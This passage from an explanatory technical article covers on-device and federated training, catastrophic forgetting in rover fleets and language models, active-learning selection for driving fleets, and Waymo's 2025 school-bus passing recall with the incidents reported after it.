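Age is counted in server updates. An update with an age of 4 and a difference of 0.5 gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or one third. With a difference of 0.05, the weight would be 0.83. This keeps outdated updates from undoing the model's progress, but it could also work against some of the people FTTE is meant to include, because an old phone whose owner has unusual data will send updates that are both late and different, and the server will discount those most.

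Tenison and colleagues mostly simulated networks of 100 devices, half of them delayed by up to 30 seconds. Compared with ordinary federated averaging on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, FTTE trained 81 per cent faster on average, measured in communication rounds, used 80 per cent less memory on the device and sent 69 per cent less data. In one test with similar data on every device, FTTE needed 705 rounds, federated averaging needed 5,000, and an existing method that also collects updates in a buffer needed 1,497. The buffered method is the fairer comparison for FTTE's server design, although it often failed to reach the target.

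That target was the accuracy FTTE reached, so the round counts don't show how much more accurate the other methods might have become with more training. Tenison told MIT News, in *Enabling privacy-preserving AI training on everyday devices*, that "we do have a tradeoff in accuracy" and that a small drop could be acceptable in some applications.

The test on real hardware used four Raspberry Pi 5 computers. FTTE reached about 72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 19 rounds with one of the models. Each Pi had 16 GB of memory, while the simulations set a limit of 64 MB. Even that limit is about 250 times the memory Lin and colleagues had. The test shows that the software runs on separate machines, but gives little evidence about smartwatches or sensors. The team plans larger experiments on real devices.

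### Fine-tuning a language model on an iPhone

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann measured complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026). They trained a small adapter on one person's past product reviews and kept the main model's 3 billion weights frozen at 4 bits.

Peak memory was 1.8 GB for very short texts and 4.1 GB for texts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). iOS closes any app that uses more than about 6 GB. At the longer length, each of the model's 36 blocks of layers produces about 282 MB of activations, so keeping them all would take about 10 GB. The phone instead saves only the input to each block and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which makes training 15 to 23 per cent slower.

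The table gives the runs on battery power. The battery figures leave out what the phone would have used anyway with its screen on.

| Reviews in the history | Starting charge | Time | Battery used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 85% | 1.74 hours | 47% | Finished |
| 550 | 85% | 3.01 hours | 79% | Shut down just before the end |
| 550 | 100% | 3.07 hours | 80% | Finished |
| 987 | 100% | 3.63 hours | 93% | Shut down just over halfway |

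The shortest run used 26.2 kilojoules. Heat slowed every run. While plugged in, the phone started at about 166 tokens a second and settled at 83 to 89, and half of the drop came in the first six minutes. iOS gives apps only a four-level heat indicator, so Geyko and colleagues could not report a temperature. They tried pausing between steps and training in bursts, but each schedule completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training.

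The adapter saves much more memory than computation. Each training step still runs forwards and backwards through the frozen model, which takes over 90 per cent of the time. Apple's MLX software, which ran the training, included a fast routine for the backward pass, but it contained errors and the program never used it. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, which made the 405-review run 1.47 times faster and cut its energy use by a third. Of ten other software packages they examined, only one had such a routine. Phone software has mostly been built to run models rather than train them, so similar repairs could reduce training time and energy use without new hardware.

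The benefit depended on the task and the user. In a test of choosing tags for films, with all training done on the phone, accuracy rose from 36.6 to 48.6 per cent across all the questions. The average gain per person was only 2.7 percentage points, because people with long histories supplied more of the questions. The eight users with 100 or more records gained 17 points on average, but their phones also had to train longest. The others gained between 0 and 4 points. Most histories were short, and training took a median of three minutes. On a server, the same method made little difference to sorting news or writing headlines, and slightly worsened results on two other writing tasks.

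Smaller models can take hours too. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on Android, and the battery fell below 60 per cent after about four hours.

### What ordinary products have yet to show

Geyko and colleagues write that the language models now on phones have the same weights for every user and do not learn from messages or emails. Their app had to stay open with the screen on because iOS did not let it use the graphics processor in the background. Android allows longer background work, but they did not measure training on Android. A phone maker could schedule training for when the phone is charging, as Google did for Gboard.

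The experiments also had labelled data. Lin and colleagues used labelled pictures, Ellis's user sorts photographs into named folders, and the film test used tags people had already chosen. A sensor on a factory wall has nobody to label its data. These studies also didn't follow a device through months of repeated updates. Ellis's program checks a new model on three held-back pictures per class by default, which could easily miss a serious mistake.

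All these systems classify inputs or produce text. None of the experiments trained an edge agent on the results of its own actions. In that kind of training, a bad update could change what the agent does next and therefore what data it collects.

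## Rover fleets: learning new terrain without forgetting the old

A device that retrains whenever its surroundings change can lose what it learned before. Wu and Huang study this problem in a fleet of Mars rovers in *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* (2026). Each rover uses a neural network to label every pixel of a camera image as soil, sand, bedrock and so on, which helps it avoid ground where it could get stuck. Researchers have mostly built such models by sending images to Earth, labelling them there and uploading a fixed model. Wu and Huang want the rovers to keep learning together on Mars. They chose federated learning to save bandwidth rather than to protect privacy, because the radio links can carry model weights but not every rover's raw images.

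In one test, the model first learns five classes (soil, sand, bedrock, rock and ridge) and then four more, including holes, one at a time. When a new class is added, the new training images have labels for that class only. Each rover keeps a small store of older labelled images, and the model still has to recognise every class it has learned so far.

The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for one class is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Suppose a hole covers 80 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels as hole, 60 of them correctly. Together they cover 80 + 100 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the score is 60 ÷ 120, or 50 per cent. mIoU is the average of the class scores, so a rare class such as holes counts as much as soil.

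### Why new training overwrites old skills

Suppose the delivery model gains a weight s for snow, so that it predicts w × distance + s × snow depth. After a summer of training, w is 10, which is correct, and s is still 0 because it hasn't snowed. Then a trip of 2 kilometres through 2 centimetres of snow takes 28 minutes instead of the predicted 20. The error is −8, and the two gradients are equal:

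gradient for w = 2 × (−8) × 2 = −32

gradient for s = 2 × (−8) × 2 = −32

Repeated training on this trip therefore raises both weights by the same amount, until w is 12, s is 2 and the model predicts 28 minutes. In spring, it predicts 24 minutes for a dry 2-kilometre trip that takes 20, so it has forgotten part of what it learned about summer.

Weights of 10 and 4 would have fitted both seasons, but training missed them because the data from the snowy trip alone did not favor them. Large networks usually have far more combinations of weights that fit both old and new tasks, but training can miss them for the same reason.

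Wu and Huang tested which layers cause forgetting. They trained a model on five classes of ground, where it scored 45.0 per cent, and trained a copy further on new classes. They then replaced groups of layers in the older model with those from the newer one. Replacing the segmentation head, the final part that turns the network's features into labels, cut the score on the original five classes to 21.4 per cent. Replacing the shallow layers lowered the score by 1.4 points, and replacing the deeper ones raised it slightly. This suggests the head is the main source of forgetting, though the test may exaggerate its share, because the new head had adapted to the newer layers and may have fitted the old ones badly.

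### Four ways to limit forgetting

**Replay** mixes stored old examples into the new training. If those examples included a dry summer trip, the delivery model would move towards weights of 10 and 4. Replay needs storage, and when space is fixed, the device can keep fewer examples of each class as the number of classes grows. A simulated rover with room for 200 images can keep 40 per class with five classes, but only 22 with nine. On a phone, replay also means keeping personal data for longer.

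**Penalties on important weights** make it costly to change the weights that old skills depend on. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + sum over weights of (λ ÷ 2) × F × (new value − old value)²

F is a weight's importance to the old task, which developers estimate from how strongly the model's predictions on old data respond to that weight. The strength λ sets how much the old task matters overall. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.5, one with an importance of 10 and the other with 0.1:

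- important weight: (1 ÷ 2) × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25
- unimportant weight: (1 ÷ 2) × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125

EWC penalizes the same change 100 times more for the important weight, so training will mostly change the other one. In the delivery model, w mattered on every summer trip and s on none, so EWC would protect w and let s adapt to snow. EWC needs no stored examples, but its importance estimates become less reliable as the weights move away from their old values.

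**Separate modules** give each task its own weights, such as an adapter, and freeze the rest. The old skill stays unchanged, as long as the system selects the right module. Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *C2FL* that such methods often need clear boundaries between tasks, which a moving device may not have.

**Gradient projection** removes the part of each training step that would change the model's results on old tasks. Changing w alters the prediction for a dry trip but changing s does not, so projection would block the change to w and let s rise to 4. Each old task further restricts how the parameters can change, so the model becomes less able to learn new tasks.

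*Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem* (Shah, Somireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with its own, FedQCL. Five simulated clients learned to recognise 100 kinds of small pictures, split into five tasks of 20. The replay methods could store 500 pictures per client. Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy.

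| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging alone | 29.1% | 12 points |
| EWC | 37.5% | 24 points |
| Basic replay | 37.7% | 24 points |
| Gradient projection (FOT) | 41.2% | 1 point |
| Replay that also stores the model's earlier outputs (DER++) | 51.0% | 6 points |
| FedQCL | 54.5% | 5 points |

A low forgetting score can be misleading. Federated averaging alone seems to forget less than EWC, but it had learned less to begin with. Gradient projection forgot almost nothing but finished about 10 points behind the better form of replay. The test was also easier than the rovers' task, because the model was given the group each picture came from.

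### Loss of plasticity

Protecting old skills too strongly can stop a model from learning new ones. Shah and colleagues note that penalties accumulate over tasks and increasingly restrict what the model can change. In their own method, giving the new task too little weight also reduced accuracy on it.

A network can become harder to train even without such restrictions, a problem called loss of plasticity. After long training on a succession of tasks, it may learn the next one more slowly, or less well, than a fresh network would. One cause is that some units end up producing zero for every input. Those units receive no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive them. Developers can reset the weights of little-used units to random values, but this may erase something that a rare task needs.

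Replay doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since a model can remember its old tasks and still be slow to learn new ones. Developers can detect the problem by training a fresh model on the newest task and comparing the two. The rover study has at most five stages of learning and Shah and colleagues' longest test has ten, so neither provides much evidence about a machine that updates every week for years.

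### Protecting the final layers and repairing them later

Wu and Huang combine replay with stronger protection for the layers that forget most. Each rover has three small extra networks, one each for the shallow layers, the deeper layers and the head. During training, these networks look at the current gradient and at features of the stored images, and propose a correction to the ordinary step:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient + protection strength × correction

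Protection is weakest for the shallow layers and strongest for the head. The extra networks train alongside the main model and stay on the rover, so they add no radio traffic. Replacing this scheme with replay that treats all layers alike lowered the final score by 3.4 to 4.9 points.

Wu and Huang also argue that preventing forgetting during training is not enough over a long mission. Each round of averaging moves the model slightly away from what suits the fleet best, while the stored examples of each class become fewer. Their mathematical argument depends on idealised assumptions, and they present it as a guide to design rather than a precise prediction.

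To address this, they train a repair network during the first task. They create heads that have learned only some of the classes, then teach the network to produce a correction that restores the missing ones. Later in the mission, each rover checks its score after every task. If the score falls below 80 per cent of its level after the first task, the rover applies a correction to the head and trains briefly on its stored images. In one test, a 90 per cent threshold triggered four repairs rather than three and raised the final score by only 0.1 points.

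In a separate test, repair raised the score on one dataset from 14.4 to 41.4 per cent in six passes over the training data, while full retraining needed 18 passes for a similar result. But the researchers created the damage by resetting the head. Years of gradual drift could also affect other layers, which the repair network does not change.

### What the rover results show

In their main experiments, Wu and Huang simulated 30 rovers using three public collections of labelled images from Mars. Each rover saw an uneven mix of terrain. They compared their method with eight others: ordinary fine-tuning with federated averaging, six methods they adapted from central training, and one designed for federated learning. The last column below shows the results of their method when trained on all the rovers' data in one place.

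| Images and order of learning | Fine-tuning | Strongest other method | Wu and Huang | Data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarsScapes, 5 classes then 1 at a time | 6.1% | 27.6% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| MarsScapes, 3 classes then 2 at a time | 8.9% | 24.4% | 27.8% | 30.1% |
| S5Mars, 5 classes then 1 at a time | 10.5% | 40.8% | 42.2% | 44.5% |
| S5Mars, 3 classes then 2 at a time | 9.4% | 30.9% | 39.2% | 41.5% |
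| AI4MARS, 2 classes then 1 at a time | 9.3% | 29.6% | 33.5% | 36.2% |

The paper's headline gains are up to 8.3 percentage points over the strongest federated baseline and up to 31.7 points over fine-tuning, and they come from different S5Mars tests. Across all five tests, the gain over the strongest alternative ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 points, but it was usually well below 8.3.

Forgetting explains only part of the gap with fine-tuning. In the test with the 31.7-point gain, the fine-tuned model still scored 51.2 per cent on soil, which it learned at the start, but only 6.2 per cent on the class it learned last, so it had never learned that class properly. Wu and Huang's model scored 25.8 per cent on holes in that test, which is low for a hazard a rover could drive into.

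The hardware test used four small robots with Raspberry Pi 5 computers, connected by Wi-Fi to a server. They trained on stored images from the same Mars collections, at lower resolution and with only three or four classes. Wu and Huang's method scored 2.3 to 3.3 points higher than the federated baseline before repair and 2.0 to 3.3 points higher afterwards. The test shows that small computers can run the training and exchange weights over a real network, but it doesn't measure whether a rover drives more safely. The researchers acknowledge that neither the Raspberry Pi nor the Wi-Fi link fully represents the equipment on Mars.

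Like the experiments on phones and microcontrollers, the rover experiments relied on labelled data, which rovers on Mars would have to get from people on Earth or some other source.

### When devices change at different times

Federation adds another way to lose a skill. Suppose one rover in a fleet of 30 reaches new terrain and needs to raise a weight by 0.60, while the others don't change it. With equal averaging, the shared weight rises by only 0.02. Later rounds can add to this, but training on the other 29 rovers will lower the weight again if the increase makes their results worse. In the AI4MARS test, several baselines scored zero on newly introduced classes. Wu and Huang explain that each rover had only a handful of examples and that averaging then removed what little it had learned.

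One response is to average models only across devices with similar data. *DriftGuard* (Han, Wu and Varghese, 2026) divides the model into a part that all devices share and a part shared only within a group. The part common to all devices contains several small subnetworks, and a gate selects which ones to use for each input. Devices send the server a summary of these selections instead of their images, and the server groups devices with similar summaries. If a group's average accuracy falls below a threshold, only that group retrains its part, but if the average over all devices falls too low, they all retrain the shared part.

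Han and colleagues tested DriftGuard on 20 simulated devices over 30 time steps, with two or three devices starting to drift at each step. The devices had to recognise objects as the pictures changed between styles such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. DriftGuard reduced the computation needed for retraining by up to 83 per cent compared with a grouping method that was also less accurate, at 52 per cent against DriftGuard's 60. Compared with the least demanding method that matched its accuracy in the same test, it reduced computation by a little over half. On 20 real Raspberry Pi 4 computers, it reduced retraining time by up to 20 per cent compared with the least demanding alternative.

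DriftGuard's server merges very small groups with their nearest neighbours, so a device with unusual data may again end up in an average that doesn't suit it. The experiments measured accuracy on each device's recent data, so they show that devices adapted to new conditions, but not whether they could still handle the old ones when those returned.

C2FL groups devices by location and pays more attention to old skills. Nearby devices elect one of their number to average their models, without a central server. A device that moves to another region keeps examples from the places it has left and replays them. It also adopts the new region's model gradually:

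new model = (1 − a) × its own model + a × the region's model

The share a is the number of rounds the device has spent in the region divided by 30, capped at 0.3. If the device's own weight is 0.40 and the region's is 0.60, the first round moves the device's weight only to about 0.407. From the ninth round, the same difference would move it to 0.46. A newly arrived device therefore has time to learn about the region without immediately overwriting what it learned elsewhere.

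Domini and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated devices that recognised handwritten characters in four regions. Ten of the devices moved to a different region every 30 rounds. Devices using C2FL kept most of their accuracy on their previous region after each move, whereas accuracy fell sharply without replay. Replay alone provided much of the improvement, and regional averaging helped devices learn faster, especially at the start. But the devices could store unlimited old examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well C2FL would work on a small sensor.

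Shah and colleagues keep a single shared model in FedQCL, but each client tracks its own forgetting. For every old task, it maintains a running total that rises when the loss on stored examples increases by more than an allowed amount:

new total = old total + increase in loss − allowed increase, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose a task's loss may rise 0.1 above its reference level. If a check finds the loss 0.3 above that level, the excess of 0.2 raises the total from 0 to 0.2. If the next check finds the same loss, the total reaches 0.4. The client multiplies the gradient from that task's stored examples by this total, so a task it keeps forgetting has more influence on training.

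This can help a client retain a skill that other clients aren't training, but the server still averages everyone's changes into one model. FedQCL also assumes that all clients move to a new task at the same time, so it's the least suited of the three methods to a fleet in which one robot encounters snow in October and another in January. DriftGuard and C2FL allow for different timing, but their groups can protect a minority only if the system identifies its members.

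### Forgetting in language models

Language models forget too, and they can lose their training to refuse harmful requests. The training method affects how much they forget. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples of good answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved the earlier abilities of language and robot models significantly better than supervised fine-tuning did when both methods reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this shift with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions.

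Reinforcement learning can change a model less than supervised training does, even when both teach it to answer correctly. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 20 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning rewards both, but the model produces A far more often, so training mostly strengthens A. Supervised examples that all use B would teach the model to give B instead. In one common form of the KL divergence, a model that always gives A has moved ln(1 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.6, from the original, compared with ln(1 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6, for one that always gives B.

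This finding could be useful on edge devices because a developer can measure the KL divergence on the new task without keeping the old data. It also suggests that supervised training could cause less forgetting if its examples stayed close to what the model would already produce. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable outcome signal, and although it causes less forgetting than supervised training, the model may still lose a rare skill.

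A deployed agent also usually gets only one attempt at each situation, since it can't return a customer to the start of a conversation. It can learn more from each attempt by storing it and training on it several times. After the first update, though, the stored attempts are no longer on-policy, because an older version of the model produced them. As the agent reuses them more, it becomes less certain that the advantage Shenfeld and colleagues found still applies.

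## Driving fleets: choosing what to learn from and checking the correction

Alphabet's Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. In October 2025 they were covering about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The software learns nothing new from most of that driving, so engineers have to find the few seconds that would improve it, then check that the resulting correction works before it reaches every car.

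The cars themselves usually train nothing, and their makers rely on central retraining with the recordings that the cars send back.

### Tesla's account of the loop

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, described one version of this process in a talk at the 2021 CVPR computer-vision conference. Tesla wanted its cars to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone, without radar. Its engineers wrote 221 triggers, or rules for when a car should save a recording. One fired when the radar and the cameras disagreed about a vehicle, and another when a detected object flickered in and out of view.

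The cars uploaded clips of about ten seconds, and software on Tesla's servers labelled the objects in them with the benefit of hindsight. If spray hides a lorry for two seconds, software with the whole clip can work out where the lorry was from its position before and afterwards, while the car has to estimate it at the time. Tesla retrained the model on the labelled clips and installed it on customers' cars, where it ran alongside the live system without controlling the car. The triggers then found the new model's mistakes, and the cycle began again. By Tesla's own account, which Karpathy gave, the company went through this cycle seven times and ended up with a million clips.

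At a Tesla investor event in 2019, Karpathy gave an example that needs even less labelling. To predict when a car in the next lane is about to cut in, engineers collect clips in which one did, go back a few seconds, and train the model on the earlier footage, using the cut-in as the label.

This loop can fail to correct a mistake at any step. The car may not save the clip, the label may be wrong, or the tests may not include the situation. Active learning addresses the first problem.

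### Choosing by uncertainty

American school buses have a hinged stop sign, the stop arm, which swings out while children get on or off. Suppose a car's model estimates the probability p that the arm of a bus ahead is out. The simplest active-learning rule selects the pictures about which the model is least certain, and the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −[p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)]

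For a picture that the model rates 50/50, this gives

−[0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1)] = 1 bit

which is the highest possible value with two answers. For one it rates 95/5,

−[0.95 × (−0.074) + 0.05 × (−4.322)] ≈ 0.29 bits

The car can calculate this without knowing the right answer, so it can rank thousands of pictures before anyone labels them. If it could upload only a few, it would keep the 50/50 picture and drop the other.

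The rule misses confident mistakes because entropy depends only on the model's probabilities. If the model is 95 per cent sure that the arm is folded but the arm is out, the entropy is 0.29 bits, the same as if the model were right, so the car discards the picture the engineers need most. A common training loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is 1 bit for the 50/50 picture and 4.3 bits for the confident mistake. Training on the mistake would therefore change the weights much more.

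### Choosing by disagreement

Another approach is to train several copies of the model from different random starting weights and look for pictures on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement is the entropy of the copies' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The table shows this measure for four copies of the stop-arm model.

| Each copy's probability that the arm is out | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
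|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

The average prediction is 50 per cent in both of the first two rows, so plain entropy is the same for both. When every copy is unsure, the picture may not contain the answer, perhaps because the lens is dirty, and then a label would teach the model little. A label is more useful when confident copies contradict each other, because at least two of them are wrong and the label would show which.

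Disagreement catches some confident mistakes that plain entropy misses, because copies trained from different starting points make partly different errors. But the copies share the same training data, including its gaps. If that data has no examples of a stop arm at dusk, all four copies may predict with high confidence that the arm is folded, as in the last row, and the disagreement score is then zero.

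### Choosing for diversity

Video is a problem for both scores because a camera that records 30 pictures a second may produce hundreds of high-scoring pictures of the same bus. The second picture is much less useful for training than the first, so selection systems also look for variety. They prefer pictures whose features, as computed by the network, are far from those of the pictures already chosen.

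Suppose a single feature describes three candidates, with values of 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0. After choosing the first, the system chooses the third, which is 5.0 away, over the second, which is only 0.1 away, even if the third has a somewhat lower uncertainty score. Diversity alone would be a poor rule because it would favor the very unusual pictures a broken camera produces, so developers generally combine it with one of the other scores.

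### Triggers from outside the model

A trigger can catch a confident mistake if it relies on something other than the model's own probabilities, such as a human driver taking over. If the driver braked when the model had assigned a high probability to the road being clear, the clip is worth reviewing however low its entropy. Hard braking, a near collision or a contradiction between two sensors can also serve as a trigger.

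Takeovers are a noisy signal of mistakes, though, because drivers also take the wheel when they change their mind about where to go, and they may let a minor mistake pass. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its operator relies more on automatic checks, remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for help, and complaints from the public. Corrections that people make to robots by hand are a related source of examples.

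### NVIDIA's comparison and later results

*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithmic and manual selection of training images for detecting pedestrians and bicycles at night. The work was done at NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software for self-driving cars. An algorithm that measured disagreement among several models picked roughly 19,000 images for labelling from about two million, and experts picked another set by hand. Adding the algorithm's choices to the training data improved detection accuracy three times as much for pedestrians, and 4.4 times as much for bicycles, as adding the experts' choices.

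These ratios compare improvements, not accuracy. If the manual choices had raised a score from 60 to 61, the algorithm's would have raised it to 63. NVIDIA also ran the test itself, on its own recordings. The result is still good evidence that people are bad at guessing which pictures are difficult for a network.

*ActiveAD* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) selects clips to train a model that plans the car's whole path rather than only detecting objects. One of its criteria is how far the planned path departs from the one a human driver took, which can expose a plan that is wrong even when the model is confident in it. With 30 per cent of nuScenes, a public collection of short drives in Boston and Singapore, the model performed about as well as the best models trained on all of it. But *ActiveAD* chose from clips that had already been collected, whereas a fleet has to decide what to keep before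 each car's storage fills up.

### Active learning when the recordings stay on the device

If the recordings can't leave the car, each car has to choose its own examples for labeling, using either the shared model from the server or a model trained only on its own data. The two models will lead to different choices. A car in Phoenix that has driven in rain twice would request labels for every wet street if it used its local model, even though the shared model had already learned about rain from cars elsewhere.

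Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) found in *Re-thinking Federated Active Learning based on Inter-class Diversity* that whether the local or the shared model is the better choice depends on how unevenly the classes are spread within each client and across all of them. Their method uses the local model to sort a client's pictures into varied groups and the shared model to pick the most uncertain picture from each group. This approach beat six other selection methods across 38 experimental settings.

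Most methods alternate many times between choosing, labelling and training, which adds traffic between clients and server. *FAST* (Li, Funk and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this traffic by having a large pretrained model roughly label every example first, then asking people to label only the most uncertain ones. With people labelling 5 per cent of the data, *FAST* outperformed earlier federated methods by 4.36 per cent on average and needed an eighth of the communication rounds.

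The tests used medical and everyday pictures, and the method is meant for clients with large datasets, such as hospitals, which also have doctors who can label scans. Cars have no equivalent expert to label their recordings, so a fleet that kept its recordings on board would have to rely on outcomes, as Tesla did with cut-ins, or on labels from another model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

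### Testing a retrained model

Once engineers have a candidate, the easiest test is to replay old recordings and compare its decisions with those of the current version. However, the other traffic in a recording can't react. If the candidate brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind may drive through it in the replay. A simulator lets the other traffic respond, but only as its programmers expect people to respond.

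Silent testing, also called shadow mode, uses real traffic instead. The candidate runs on the car's computer and receives the same camera images as the live system, but does not control the car. The computer records where the two differ. Suppose the live system waits behind a school bus and the candidate would have driven on after four seconds. Engineers can find that clip, label it and correct the fault before the candidate drives anyone.

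The method can't show what would have happened if the candidate had been driving. The candidate would have driven past the bus, but the live car is still waiting after four seconds, so there is no pass to observe. A candidate that slows down too late for a bus may also look fine, because the live system has already slowed the car. Some faults therefore appear only when the new version is driving.

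### Staged release and mixed versions

For this reason companies release updates in stages, first to a few cars and then to more. A small first stage limits the harm a fault can do, but it is also likely to miss rare faults. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives two million miles a week, and a new version has a fault that occurs about once in 100,000 miles. The whole fleet would produce about 20 such faults a week. A first stage of 30 cars would drive 20,000 miles a week and produce 0.2 faults on average, so the chance of seeing none in a week is 82 per cent (e^−0.2). With 300 cars, the expected number is two and the chance of seeing none falls to about 14 per cent.

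When an update repairs a dangerous fault, releasing it in stages keeps some cars on the faulty version for longer. The fleet also runs two versions at once, so engineers have to know which one the car was running in each incident. Otherwise they may attribute the old version's mistakes to the new one, or train again on recordings of a fault they have already corrected.

Privately owned cars are harder to correct. One may sit for weeks in an underground garage with no signal, and its owner may postpone the installation. A rollback has to reach the same cars through the same network. Waymo had trouble with school buses even though it has about the easiest conditions for correcting a fleet, since it owns its cars and can see which version each one is running.

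### How Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were flashing or the stop arm was out.

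The older feature had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed, in a part of the software that has no special connection with school buses. Testing the new predictions for accuracy might not have revealed the problem, because it was in how another part of the system used them.

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. The company's own monitoring found this event, the first that Waymo later traced to this fault. On the same date, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stop at a school bus, then drive round the front and along the other side while children were getting off. That report led NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October. Given Waymo's mileage, the agency judged it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

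By then Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the correction and then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

On 2 December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In the United States, a software defect that affects safety can require a formal recall even when no car has to visit a garage. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient when it announced the recall.

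According to the filing, the corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The filing doesn't specify whether Waymo retrained a model, changed a hand-written rule or did both to do this. The same release also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, so it is harder to attribute any later improvement to a single change.

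### Violations during and after the update

The best outside record of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses comes from Austin, Texas, where Waymo operates with Uber. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras record any vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out, and the district's police review the footage before issuing a citation. Few fleets get such a good outcome signal from an outside party. In other cities, the number of known incidents may depend as much on camera coverage as on how the cars drive.

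On 20 November 2025 the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

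The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The evidence supports the claim about speed better than the claim that the updates weren't working. Installation began on 5 November and ended on the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo dated the last of the 12 citations that it traced to the fault to 14 November, before installation had finished. At 1.5 violations a week, an unchanged fleet would have committed about three in those 15 days, so the five violations don't show an improvement either, but the numbers are too small to establish whether the updates worked.

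In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo exactly which software version was involved in each incident, which vehicles had received each change, and whether and when the company had withdrawn the old version.

A staged rollout can't explain the later violations, because Waymo says every car had been updated by 17 November. The table combines reports from the district and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but can't order a recall.

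| Date | Reported in Austin | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 November 2025 | Five violations | Old software possible until 17 November |
| December 2025 | Three violations | Under investigation |
| 12 January 2026 | Car passes a bus that is loading students | Car resumed after a remote worker's wrong answer; still under investigation |
| 14 January 2026 | Incident with a bus on a special-needs route | Under investigation |
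| 25 March 2026 | Car passes a bus that is loading students | Under investigation |

The December violations come from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, and the March incident from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, five more than in its November letter. That is about 0.6 a week, well below the earlier 1.5, although schools were closed for part of the time. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district's figures are consistent with that, but they also show that the cars were still illegally passing school buses.

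### The wrong answer from a remote worker

The November correction, as Waymo described it, did not address the cause of the 12 January incident. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the incident from video. The Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction from the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

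This is close to active learning in live traffic. The car referred a case it could not settle alone to a person, who gave it the wrong label. Retraining the car to recognise stop arms more reliably could reduce the number of questions, but as long as a human answer can override a correct decision to wait, the system also depends on the people who answer and what they can see on their screens. A company that used such answers as training labels would also train its model to make the mistake. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December to explain the role of remote workers around school buses.

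### Testing for a rare mistake

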